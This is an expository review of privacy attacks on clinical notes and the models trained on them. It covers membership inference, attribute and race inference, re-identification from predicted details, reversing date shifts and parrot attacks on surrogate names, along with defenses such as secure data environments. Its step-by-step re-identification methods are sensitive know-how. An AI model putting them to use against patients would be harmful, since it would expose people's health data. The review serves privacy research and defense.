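Medical researchers have mostly used BERT and its relatives to study whether a hospital can safely share a model trained on its notes. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) took MIMIC-III, a large collection of de-identified intensive care records, and inserted false names drawn at random from US government lists. They then trained BERT on 1.2 million notes and tried to recover from the model which conditions each of 27,906 named patients had.

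One test gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with [MASK]" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted the gap. The score was the AUC, the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. With conditions taken from billing codes, the smaller BERT model scored 0.61 and the larger one 0.65. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the name, scored 0.93.

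Beating chance was therefore no sign that the model had linked names to conditions. Further tests pointed the same way:

- Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the notes hardly changed the smaller model's score.
- When Lehman and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition, it scored 0.92. Without the name it scored 0.93.
- A version of BERT that trained only on sentences of the form "this patient has this condition" reached 0.78 on a second list of conditions, where ranking by frequency again scored 0.93.

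The notes gave BERT little to learn from, because only 0.3 percent of the sentences mention a patient's last name. When attacks made the model generate text, 24 percent of the sentences containing a patient's name and a condition gave a condition that patient really had, compared with 12 percent for a BERT that had never seen the notes. Lehman and colleagues could not tell whether the higher rate came from memorizing patients or from learning which conditions are common in intensive care. They warn that larger models that generate text more naturally, such as GPT-3, may leak more.

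Random names also rule out one kind of leak, in which a model guesses a patient's condition from their real name. A woman called Mildred, for example, is probably older than one called Kayla, and so is more likely to have broken a hip. A model could learn that from unrelated text and apply it to a patient it has never encountered. A name drawn at random has no connection with age, family background or home region, so it gives no clue to any condition.

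The experiment therefore tests whether BERT memorized which names went with which conditions, and by these methods it mostly had not. The experiment can't show how well a model would do with real names, or how much a patient's real conditions reveal about their age or neighborhood, because those correlations were either missing from the data or outside the test.

### Recognizing a patient's note

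Membership inference can succeed on clinical notes even after all the names are removed. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to assign the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes, using 8,066 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III with no names added. The attacker already has a patient's note, removes the identifiers and submits it to the classifier. If the classifier assigns codes with unusual confidence, the note was probably in its training data.

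The attack had an AUC of 0.79. Its advantage, the share of training notes it flagged minus the share of other notes it flagged, was 0.47. An attack that flagged 67 percent of the training notes and 20 percent of the others would have that advantage. These results are close to a worst case, because the attack program was trained on notes labeled by whether they were in the model's training data. A real attacker would have to use a shadow model instead.

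This attack doesn't recover anything the sanitizer removed. The attacker must already know whose note it is and have most of its contents. They learn only that the patient was in the training set, which matters if, say, everyone in it had been treated for addiction. The test also can't show how much de-identification helped, because MIMIC-III has no public version with the real names to compare. The court cases allow that comparison, and there the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82.

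Giving the classifier less text reduced the risk slightly. With half as many notes, each cut from 4,000 tokens to 1,500, the attack's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The classifier also became less accurate. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned codes, fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

Sarkar and colleagues then replaced the real notes with synthetic ones. They extracted key phrases from each real note and had GPT-3.5 write a new patient description containing those phrases in the same order. A classifier trained on the synthetic notes did almost as well on real patients as one trained on the same number of real notes, with an F1 score of 0.66 to 0.68 against 0.69. But an attacker who had the real notes could still tell which ones had been used to make the synthetic notes. The attacker's advantage fell only from 0.37 to between 0.32 and 0.35. The phrases that made the synthetic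 notes useful came from particular patients, and using fewer of them lowered the attacker's advantage only a little.

Vakili and Dalianis had earlier compared BERT-type models trained on real and on pseudonymized clinical text. By Sarkar and colleagues' account, membership inference worked about equally well on both. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that such attacks are a poor way to measure the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues accept that, but also conclude from the same result that replacing names does not protect a note against membership inference. They also object that the earlier test used only the sentences containing names, which no medical application would do.

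The two conclusions are compatible. A model may be unable to reveal a patient's real name, because the name was not in its training data, and still recognize the rest of the note. Surrogates may even help the attacker, because a model can memorize a false name as easily as a real one. A sentence with a false name can therefore be as distinctive as the original, whereas a mask looks the same in every note.

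Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, looked for words that occur in only one patient's records, which may make a note recognizable even after its names are removed. Such a word might be as ordinary as "vertebra" if it appears in nobody else's notes. In a set of hospital discharge summaries, 60 percent of distinct words occurred in only one patient's records, although these words made up less than 3 percent of the running text. Half of the patients had more than 20 such words. A sanitizer that searches for names and dates leaves nearly all of them in place.

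Boutet and colleagues trained three BERT-type models on these summaries, with the direct identifiers either left in or replaced by "X". Their attack counted how many of a patient's unique words the model could be made to predict, and was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the patients who were not in the training data. Against RoBERTa Large, the biggest of the three, it identified 31 percent of the training patients when the identifiers were left in and 27 percent when they were replaced. Against the smaller BERT, it identified 11 percent when they were left in and 15 percent when they were replaced. Replacing the identifiers therefore did not reliably protect patients. The attacker is an auditor who has the training data and knows which words to look for, and an outsider would find the attack harder.

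Differential privacy reduced the number of identifiers that the models predicted, but it hurt their performance far more than in the court cases. With it, RoBERTa Large correctly predicted about 50 percent of hidden words, compared with 83 percent after ordinary training and 79 percent after training on the pseudonymized notes. This is probably partly because Boutet and colleagues had only about 900 summaries, and hiding each record takes more noise in a small dataset. Lukas and colleagues had the same problem with a set of 1,268 court cases, on which they could not train a model that was both reasonably private and useful.

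Boutet and colleagues found a less demanding remedy. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and they changed the training program so that it never hid a name or a word unique to one patient. The model could still use these words as context but never had to predict them. At the same rate of false alarms, the attack on RoBERTa Large now identified only 2 percent of the training patients, and the model remained good at predicting ordinary words. The method has no formal guarantee. It also protects only the model, so anyone who receives the notes can still read every unusual word in them.

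## Predicting patients' details from de-identified clinical notes

Someone who receives de-identified notes can use a language model to guess the details that the hospital removed. The model infers these details from the text of each note rather than recalling them from the original. Jiang and colleagues used a causal graph to explain why such guesses should be possible, and measured how often they succeed on real hospital notes.

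### Six details from New York notes

Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran them through Philter, a program that uses rules and dictionaries to find identifiers. They also had the original records, so they could label each redacted note with six true details: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

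They then fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a model with 110 million weights, to predict each detail from the redacted text. They started from a version trained only on general text, with no clinical notes. They trained on four-fifths of the patients, used another tenth to choose the best version of each model, and tested on the remaining tenth, about 17,000 people. No patient had notes in more than one of these groups, so a model could not do well by memorizing patients from training.

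The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7 percent of the time. It beat random guessing on the other five details even with only 1,000 training examples. But random guessing, which picks every option equally often, is easy to beat when some options are more common than others. If 40 percent of the patients lived in one borough, always naming that borough would be right 40 percent of the time, while a random pick among six options would be right only about 17 percent of the time. The AUC is a better measure because always giving the same answer scores 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

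| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50% |
| The diagnosis only | 58.57% |
| The de-identified note | 78.35% |
| The original note | 82.78% |

The diagnosis alone is a weak clue, but it is still useful because New York's neighborhoods differ in age, income and health. In maps by Jiang and colleagues, the share of patients with public insurance ranged from 6 to 88 percent across ZIP codes, and the average age from 26 to 84. Some of these extremes probably come from ZIP codes with very few patients, since the maps include any with at least ten records.

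Removing the identifiers lowered the AUC by only 4.43 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. But a model that could read each patient's address should score close to 100 percent. The model scored 82.78 percent on the original notes, which suggests that most of them gave no usable address and Philter had little to remove. The small drop therefore can't show how well redaction works on notes that do contain an address.

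The reason the score rose from 58.57 to 78.35 percent is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues mainly credit non-sensitive details, a category in which they include hobbies. But a complete note also adds medical information, including medications, test results and procedures. NYU Langone also has three sites with different patient populations. If each site has its own templates or abbreviations, the model could identify the site and predict a nearby borough without using anything about the patient's life. Testing one site at a time would show how much this contributes.

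Place names that Philter missed would also raise the score, since one leftover "Bronx" gives the answer. How much a tool misses varies widely between sets of notes. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one model trained on a standard collection found only 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. A low miss rate also doesn't show how identifiable the patients remain. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested tools on notes from one UK hospital group and measured how well they redacted the notes, but not the remaining risk that patients could be identified.

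### Which details had the hospital removed?

Some correct predictions are of details that sanitization did not remove, because Safe Harbor, the HIPAA method that removes a list of identifiers, treats the six details differently.

| Detail | Options | Does Safe Harbor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | No |
| Year of the note | 10 | No |
| Type of insurance | 2 | No, only the plan number |
| Income of the area | 2 | No, but it removes the full ZIP code |
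| Borough | 6 | Yes, but three digits of the ZIP code may stay |
| Month of the note | 12 | Yes |

Safe Harbor does not remove sex, year or insurance type, so predicting them does not recover anything it removed. A mention of a pregnancy or a prostate exam reveals the patient's sex, which helps explain the 99.7 percent result for sex. Predicting income level is attribute inference, because Jiang and colleagues derived it from the ZIP code and it was probably never in the notes.

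The borough is one of the removed details, but New York's ZIP codes make it a weaker example than it seems. Codes starting with 104 are in the Bronx, and those starting with 112 are in Brooklyn. Safe Harbor lets a hospital publish those three digits because far more than 20,000 people live in each area. The model still had to infer the borough from other clues, because Philter is supposed to remove the whole code. The month is the only one of the six details that Safe Harbor always hides, and Jiang and colleagues describe its signal in the notes as the subtlest.

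### From a profile to a person

Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to look for individual patients:

1. The model ranks the options for each of the six details.
2. The attacker keeps the likeliest options, perhaps two boroughs and three months.
3. The attacker selects everyone in a patient database who fits.
4. The attacker picks one person from this group at random.

The chance of naming the right patient is

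P(right person) = P(patient is in the group) × 1 / (size of the group)

For example, if the group contains the patient 10 percent of the time and has 30 members, the attacker succeeds 0.33 percent of the time. Keeping more options makes the group more likely to include the patient but also makes it larger. One wrong detail excludes the patient, so Jiang and colleagues calculate the chance of a correct group by multiplying the six success rates. This is exact only if a mistake about one detail doesn't make a mistake about another more likely, which is probably not true of borough and area income.

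With the best of all combinations of cutoffs, the attack named the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. An attacker who always guessed the most common value of each detail succeeded at most 0.0091 percent of the time, or about once in 11,000.

That baseline is low because it ignores details that an attacker could often read directly in the note. Sex and year together divide the patients into 20 groups. If the database lists all 170,283 patients, an attacker who knows only these two details and picks at random from the right group will succeed about 20 times in 170,283 attempts, or 0.012 percent of the time. The model succeeded almost 30 times as often, so most of its advantage came from the other four details. An attacker who knew all six details could divide the patients into at most 5,760 groups and would succeed at most about 3.4 percent of the time.

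To train the model, the attacker in this experiment also needed notes from the same hospital labeled with the patients' true details, which a real attacker would struggle to get. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a similar problem with MIT News in January 2026 while discussing attacks on medical AI models. Ghassemi asked, from the position of an attacker who already holds protected records, "why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?"

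The objection is weaker against the NYU attack. Somebody with stolen records on some patients could train a model on them and apply it to other patients' notes. Jiang and colleagues name data breaches as one source of such records. According to MIT News, HHS recorded 747 health data breaches in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

The attacker's other advantage was a complete database that included the month and year of each note. A hospital has such a database, but a voter roll doesn't record hospital visits or insurance. A voter roll could supply only sex, borough and area income, which make at most 24 groups. On a roll of 4.8 million voters, the average group would have 200,000 people. Safe Harbor lets hospitals leave ages up to 89 in the notes, and adding age would reduce the groups to a few thousand people each.

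The success rate depends on the size of the database, so it doesn't carry over easily to other settings. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34 percent to the 278 million urban residents of the United States and estimate that more than 800,000 people would be exposed. To expose that many, an attacker would need a patient list and a suitable model for each hospital system. If the attacker instead searched one national list using the same six details, far more people would match each set of details, and the success rate would be far lower.

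In other respects the estimate is conservative. It assumes that an attacker chooses at random from the final group, but a determined attacker would search social media for further clues. Some patients also face a higher risk than the average. The six details don't include a diagnosis, and a patient with a rare disease may be the only match in a database that lists diagnoses. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* points out that HIPAA's Expert Determination method treats this kind of clinical context as part of the risk. Safe Harbor's list doesn't include it.

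An attacker may be able to re-identify a patient without predicting any of the removed details. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reads messages about an emergency patient and extracts facts that are still in them, such as vital signs, the main complaint and whether the patient came by ambulance. A program then counts how many of 205,504 patients in a hospital registry have a visit that matches these quasi-identifiers. The test treats the patient as re-identified if ten or fewer match.

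### Matching notes to whole profiles

A 2024 experiment with records from Weill Cornell Medicine matched notes to patients directly, without the separate predictions. It used two encoders, models that turn text into a list of numbers, one for redacted notes and one for patient profiles. Training moved each note's numbers closer to those of the correct patient's profile and further from those of other profiles. To try to identify the patient in a new note, the researchers looked for the profile with the closest numbers.

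This method can use any connection between a note and a profile, including ones that nobody thought to list as an attribute. The researchers tried it on notes redacted by Philter and by two neural networks. The most effective of these redaction tools was ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text. Even after ClinicalBERT had masked all the identifiers found in the notes, the method matched 9 percent of the notes to the right patient.

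That is about 26 times the best rate at NYU, but the two figures aren't comparable because the Weill Cornell researchers selected notes in a way that favored the attacker. The success rate also depends on how many profiles the attacker has to choose from and how much each one contains. In both studies, the attacker needed identified records for training.

### Race in notes that don't mention it

Safe Harbor doesn't require removing race, so a de-identified note may state it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed mentions of race from clinical notes to see whether a model could still infer it. They used nursing notes on about 58,000 patients who described themselves as Black or white. Half were from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the MIMIC records come from, and half from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They deleted words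 such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from all the notes. From the Columbia notes they also deleted neighborhoods, area codes and hospitals that hinted at race.

The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia. It was much simpler than a language model, combining two classifiers that used only which words occurred in a patient's notes, regardless of order.

Some of the most predictive words named diseases that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell anemia and asthma. Others concerned religion or background, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "kosher" for white patients. Nurses' wording also differed by race. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" strongly predicted a white patient, although Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for these symptoms to be rarer in Black patients. They suspect that staff may miss them on darker skin. In the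 Boston data, notes on married women mentioned a husband for 64 percent of white patients and 50 percent of Black patients.

Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only from 0.83 to 0.73. A sanitizer would therefore have to find a large number of weak clues, many of them ordinary medical words that researchers need.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to judge ten of the redacted notes each. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The survey doesn't support Adam and colleagues' conclusion that models can detect race where human experts can't. They chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also score about 50 percent on those ten. The best model had also read all of a patient's notes together,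 while the physicians saw single notes.

A further experiment showed that a model's recommendations can depend on race even if the model never receives race as a label. Adam and colleagues took real notes from equal numbers of Black and white patients, invented treatment decisions biased against the Black patients, and trained a model to predict those decisions from the redacted notes. When the invented decisions favored white patients by 30 percentage points, the model recommended the treatment to Black patients almost 10 points less often than to white patients. The model was less biased than the invented decisions because the notes reveal race imperfectly, but deleting every explicit mention of race did not prevent the bias.

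### Larger models and web search

The classifiers in that study learned from labeled patients which words go with which race. A general language model can already have such associations from its earlier training. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for these associations in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to particular kinds of text.

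Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the feature that best distinguished Black from white patients. In both models, that feature responded to mentions of African Americans. On its own, it distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. It also responded to high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black women, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

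The race labels helped Ahsan and Wallace find the feature, but the models had formed it before they processed these patients' notes. An attacker without labeled notes could therefore use the same associations, though they may be inaccurate. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88 percent of them Black. A model that exaggerates a connection this much will often guess wrong about real patients.

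In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's summary of a note still contains clues to the patient's race. They had the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 summarize de-identified records of hospital stays, then trained classifiers to assign each patient to one of five racial groups. The groups were equal in size in the test, so chance was 20 percent. A classifier using the summaries was right about 30 percent of the time, and it did equally well on summaries written by doctors. A classifier using an average of the model's internal representation of the original note was right about 32 percent of the time.

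Explicit mentions of race can explain only part of this. If they are as rare as in the summaries Ahsan and Wallace used, they would add three or four percentage points to the 20 percent expected by chance. The remaining gain is real but small, and the classifiers were still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

None of these clinical experiments used a model close to the current frontier. The strongest models mostly run on their developers' servers, and *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* points out that data agreements and hospital policy often forbid researchers from sending notes there. An attacker with stolen notes could ignore these rules, so the published results may understate what an attacker could infer.

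Some evidence on stronger attackers comes from outside medicine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed the direct identifiers and told models to name each person. With web search, the five best setups succeeded 47 to 48 percent of the time. Without search, three models with downloadable weights named 15 to 28 percent of the people. In six of the setups with search, 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence names were correct, whereas the NYU attacker has no way to tell which of the 300 guesses is the correct name.

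These interviews are easier to re-identify than clinical notes because Wen and Li chose people who had linked on Reddit to pages about themselves, while few patients have their illnesses described on the web. When they searched 1,250 real anonymized interviews about work, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4 percent. A patient whose note mentions an unusual job or a reported accident is more exposed than one whose note contains only symptoms and test results.

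### Known attacks and controlled access

Ford and colleagues consider the practical danger very low when hospitals also control who can use the notes. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Researchers carried out most of these attacks to prove they were possible. Only one of the six datasets met a recognized standard such as HIPAA's, and there the attackers identified 0.013 percent of the patients. Ford and colleagues also found no report of anyone identifying a patient from MIMIC-III, which many researchers have used for years.

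The review is from 2011, so its count doesn't cover attacks with modern language models. A criminal who identified a patient would also have little reason to publish the result. Still, the lack of known cases suggests such attacks have not been a common source of harm. Thieves can often get names and diagnoses together by breaking into a hospital's systems, which is simpler than inferring them from redacted notes.

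Ford and colleagues rely more on secure data environments, in which the hospital or a trusted organization keeps the notes on its own computers and approved researchers log in to use them. Researchers can't bring in another dataset without permission, and staff check their results before they leave the environment. At the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, a patient-led committee reviews every application to use the records. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that run such environments, including this trust.

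Ford and colleagues estimate the remaining risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the sanitizer misses an identifier, that an attacker recognizes it, and that the attacker gets access to the notes. They put the last two close to zero, and the best tools miss 1 to 3 percent of identifiers. But this calculation covers only missed identifiers. The NYU attack uses clues that remain even when the sanitizer misses nothing, so a better sanitizer would not lower that risk.

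Ford and colleagues separately discuss clues such as a note that a patient left prison on a certain date, or lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator. They argue that an attacker could use such details against only one person at a time, and would already need to know something about that person. That limit is weaker now that a model can read thousands of notes and search for each patient automatically. Ford and colleagues also accept that nobody can calculate this risk for free text in advance, because each note contains different details.

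The case for low risk therefore rests mainly on controlled access. A secure environment blocks the matching step of the NYU attack because the attacker can't bring in a list of patients. It doesn't stop an approved researcher from inferring a patient's race or borough, although checks on results make it harder to take those inferences out of the environment. It also doesn't fully protect a model that leaves the environment after training on the notes, since membership inference can work even when the notes contain no names.

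Ford and colleagues warn that controls can also cause delays and refusals that prevent research that would benefit patients. They say fields such as mental health suffer most because so much of their information exists only as text. Jiang and colleagues want access rules to become stricter as the risk rises, with vetting of researchers and regular audits. UK practice is already close to this. In the United States, HIPAA lets a hospital sell notes that meet Safe Harbor, and a buyer that stores them on its own computers can compare them with any other data it has.

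## What placeholders and substitute values reveal

A sanitizer usually replaces each detail it removes with a placeholder or a false value. The replacement can show what kind of detail was removed, how long it was and where else it appeared. It also affects how easily a reader can spot details the sanitizer missed.

### What each replacement gives away

The table shows what six kinds of replacement leave visible in Ruth Calloway's note.

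| Replacement | Example | What still shows |
|---|---|---|
| One mark for everything | a lighthouse keeper from [MASK] | Where a detail stood |
| One mark per letter | a lighthouse keeper from XXXX XXXXX | Its length and number of words |
| Type tag | a lighthouse keeper from [TOWN] | What kind of detail it was |
| Numbered tag | [NAME_1] has a brother, [NAME_2] | Which mentions refer to the same person |
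| Surrogate | a lighthouse keeper from Westry | Any trait the program copies from the original |
| Shifted date | 2 June 2023 instead of 14 March 2023 | The time between events |

Even a plain mask often reveals the type of detail it replaced. In MIMIC-IV-Note, a newer collection from the hospital behind MIMIC-III, the same blank stands for every removed detail. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* describes simple rules for inferring what each blank had been, so that a program could refill it with an invented value. For example, the rules treat a blank after "Dr." as a clinician's surname and a blank beside a clock time as a date. In the half of the corpus set aside for development, the rules identified the type of 59 percent of the blanks. A random sample of 100 of the remaining blanks, read in context, had all been names.

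A placeholder that keeps the length of the original text reveals the most when it replaces a name or place. If only six of a state's 300 coastal towns have names made up of a four-letter word followed by a five-letter word, "XXXX XXXXX" narrows the candidates to those six. The length of a phone number reveals nothing, because phone numbers within a country tend to be the same length. Using a placeholder of the same length for every item avoids the problem.

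Numbered tags help both researchers and attackers follow a person through a record. Someone who works out from one sentence who [NAME_2] is learns everything the record says about that person. The risk is greater if the program calculates each tag from the name, because anyone who knows the formula can run a list of names through it and see which one gives the same tag.

Substitute values reveal whatever the sanitizing program preserves to keep the text natural. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's system matches false names to the patient's gender but not to their ethnicity. A woman's false name therefore still indicates her gender, but not her family background.

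### Dates that move together

Researchers often need to know how long a patient stayed in hospital or how soon a side effect followed a drug. If a program replaced each date independently, the record could show a patient going home before being admitted. The standard solution is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. This keeps the intervals correct, but anyone who works out one of the real dates can calculate the rest.

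Suppose a hospital's program moves each patient's dates forward by between 1 and 365 days. It moves the dates in Ruth's record forward by 80 days but leaves the word "Christmas" unchanged.

| Date in the shared record | Entry | Real date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2019 | Broke her wrist | 5 June 2019 |
| 15 March 2023 | Came in from Christmas lunch with chest pain | 25 December 2022 |
| 22 March 2023 | Went home | 1 January 2023 |
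| 2 June 2023 | Came back with chest pain | 14 March 2023 |

Only one Christmas fell in the 365 days before 15 March 2023, and it was 80 days earlier. The offset must therefore be 80 days, and subtracting it from the dates of the other entries gives their real dates too, including one from almost four years earlier. If the hospital allowed offsets of up to ten years, the mention of Christmas would leave ten possibilities, and a reference to a storm or an election could identify the right one. The search is easier if a hospital shifts dates by whole weeks to keep the days of the week correct, because there are then only 52 possible offsets in a year.

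The intervals between visits can identify a patient even if nobody finds the offset. Five visits within a year can have about 700 million different patterns of gaps. Standard follow-up schedules make some patterns much more common than others, but an attacker who has a person's insurance bills could still look for a record with the same gaps.

Simple date replacement can also leave contradictions that reveal the original. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient born on Tuesday, 12 June 1973. A program changes the birth date to 18 June 1980 but leaves "Tuesday", although the new date was a Wednesday. It also leaves the visit date, 5 September 2023, and the patient's remark that they have had a pain for the past six months, since around their 50th birthday, which together point to a birth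 year of 1973.

Das and colleagues worry that such errors make the record useless for research, but the errors also leak private information. A reader who trusts the visit date can work out that the patient was born between March and September 1973, and only about 26 days in that period were Tuesdays. Their program checks the new dates against ages, weekdays and the seasons in which illnesses occur, and it raised a score for consistent timing from 46 to 91.9 percent. Fewer contradictions give an attacker fewer clues, but the program still uses one offset per patient, so an attacker could use a missed holiday to undo the shift, as in Ruth's record.

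### How many identifiers the tools miss

A program can only replace the identifiers it finds. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* reports a test of several free tools on intensive care nursing notes containing 889 identifiers, all realistic surrogates.

| Tool | Identifiers missed | Share of removals that were identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model combined with a clinical tagger and pattern rules | 10 | 54% |
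| deid, a rule-based program with local word lists | 24 | 73% |
| Stanford/Penn, a clinical tagger | 35 | 64% |
| Philter | 76 | 7% |
| GLiNER, a general-purpose tagger | 206 | 11% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 597 | 59% |

The comparison favors deid because its developers built it on these same notes. Results also vary with the text. Stanford/Penn missed 4 percent of the identifiers in the nursing notes but 26 percent in a set of discharge summaries.

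Even a low miss rate leaves identifiers in many documents. The discharge summaries contained an average of 59 identifiers each. If a tool missed one identifier in 100, and each miss were independent, 45 percent of summaries with 59 identifiers would contain at least one that the tool missed. The real share would probably be lower, because a tool that misses a name once tends to miss it again in the same document.

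All these rates depend on people having marked every identifier correctly. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, found that annotators often don't. They tested eight language models and several older tools on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to replace the 18 Safe Harbor categories, found 96 percent of the marked identifiers. Stanford's tool TiDE found 76 percent, although it ran without the list of patients' real details that it normally uses.

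The overall rates mostly reflect performance on dates, which made up 72 percent of the marked identifiers. Other identifiers were harder to find. TiDE found only 16 percent of the unusual identifying codes, and even the best language models found 50 to 78 percent. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a building. When Palacios and colleagues named such terms in the instructions, Sonnet missed only 13 of them. They wrote those instructions after studying the errors in these same notes, so the improvement might be smaller on other notes.

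The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. The scoring counted these as errors, but an expert reviewed 49 instances and judged every one to be a real identifier. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the marking in the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most. This raised Sonnet's miss rate in those notes from 2.8 percent of identifiers to 15.3 percent. The ten notes were the worst cases, so the miss rate for all 100 is probably closer to the original figure.

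Many of the overlooked terms were names of hospitals, buildings and operating rooms. Someone who receives notes from Texas Children's Hospital learns little from "TCH", but in a corpus pooled from many hospitals, the abbreviation would reveal where the patient was treated. Palacios and colleagues note that the combination of places a patient visits can be distinctive.

### Hiding real names among false ones

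Placeholders make missed identifiers easy to spot. If a tool changes Ruth's note to "[NAME], 52 ... Her brother Tom is on [PHONE]", any reader can see that Tom is a real name. If the note instead reads "Helen Marsh, 52 ... Her brother Tom is on 555-0174", Tom could be a substitute too. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight".

In a pilot study reported in *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013), three readers looked for the real identifiers left among surrogates in 81 medical notes and missed about 90 percent of them. If a tool detects 94 percent of identifiers and readers recognize only a tenth of the remaining 6 percent, the effective protection rises to 99.4 percent. Readers did better in the same group's 2020 study, where about 70 percent of the leaked identifiers stayed hidden from them, according to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*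 (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025). That would put the same tool's effective protection at about 98 percent.

A machine can do better still, because detection tools make predictable mistakes. Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues (2019), in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away*, tested what they call a parrot attack on 800 outpatient notes from Washington State:

1. The attacker takes half of the released notes and marks everything that looks like an identifier, whether it is real or false.
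2. The attacker trains a tagger on these marks. It learns much the same habits as the hospital's own tagger.
3. The new tagger searches the other half of the notes.
4. The attacker looks for identifiers that the new tagger overlooked. The hospital's tagger probably overlooked them too, in which case they are real.

The attacker picked out 211 of 310 leaked identifiers but also mistook 191 surrogates for leaks. About a third of the leaks stayed hidden, and only about half of the attacker's picks were real leaks. Against this attack, a tool that finds 94 percent of identifiers would effectively protect about 96 percent, so surrogates still help, but much less than the pilot study suggested.

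These tests concern an attacker who browses the notes and tries to tell real names from false ones. Surrogates give less protection against someone who already has a name in mind. If an acquaintance searches the notes for "Ruth Calloway" and finds the name, it is probably real, because a program picking false names at random would rarely produce that combination.

The way a program repeats surrogates also affects how well it hides the real name. Suppose Ruth's name appears 20 times in her record. If the program replaces it with "Helen Marsh" 19 times and misses it once, the odd name out is probably the real one. If the program instead draws a new false name for each mention, a missed real name is one of 20 different names, but the record becomes hard to follow. Osborne and colleagues compared both methods with a compromise that uses a Markov chain, so the choice of each surrogate depends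 on the one before it. In both simulations and real notes, the Markov chain consistently protected patients better than always using the same name.

Hospitals already use surrogates. Stanford combines them with TiDE and manual checks. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on Scottish health records, which stayed in a secure data environment, and reported minimal risk.

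### Swapping words at random

A sanitizer can also avoid having to recognize every identifier by replacing words throughout the text with randomly chosen ones, under a limit borrowed from differential privacy. This adds noise to the words rather than to a model's weights, as differentially private training does.

Many of these sanitizers represent each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together. They move the point a random distance and write down whichever word is now nearest. Let x and x′ be two words that might have stood in the original, z the word in the sanitized text and d(x,x′) the distance between x and x′. The sanitizer M guarantees that

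P(M(x) = z) ≤ e^(ε·d(x,x′)) · P(M(x′) = z)

If ε is 1 and two towns are half a unit apart, one town can be at most 1.6 times as likely as the other to produce the word a reader sees. For a town and a medicine five units apart, the limit is 148 times. The method is therefore better at hiding which of several similar words was in the original text than at hiding the general subject. A larger ε means less noise, and when ε is 10, the limit for the two towns is also 148 times.

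The guarantee covers one word at a time, and the budgets for all the words in a document add up. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) used Yelp reviews averaging 209 words. At an ε of 1 per word, the budget for an average review is about 208. For two reviews whose words all differ by one unit, the limit is e^208, a number with 91 digits, so the guarantee for the whole review is practically meaningless.

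The sanitized text also keeps the original's exact number of words and their order, and with weak noise many of the words don't change. Meisenbacher and colleagues show an email about plans for a weekend in Bolinas, California, after a friend's birthday. At an ε of 20, the sanitized version still contains "karen", "bolinas" and "b-day". At an ε of 1, the same method turns the opening into "tabloid collingwood mules", and hardly anything useful remains.

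Tong and colleagues tested their rule for guessing the original words. The attacker uses 1,000 sentences similar to the private ones to estimate how common each word is, then combines these estimates with the known replacement probabilities to shortlist ten candidates. A version of BERT then selects the candidate that best fits the rest of the sentence.

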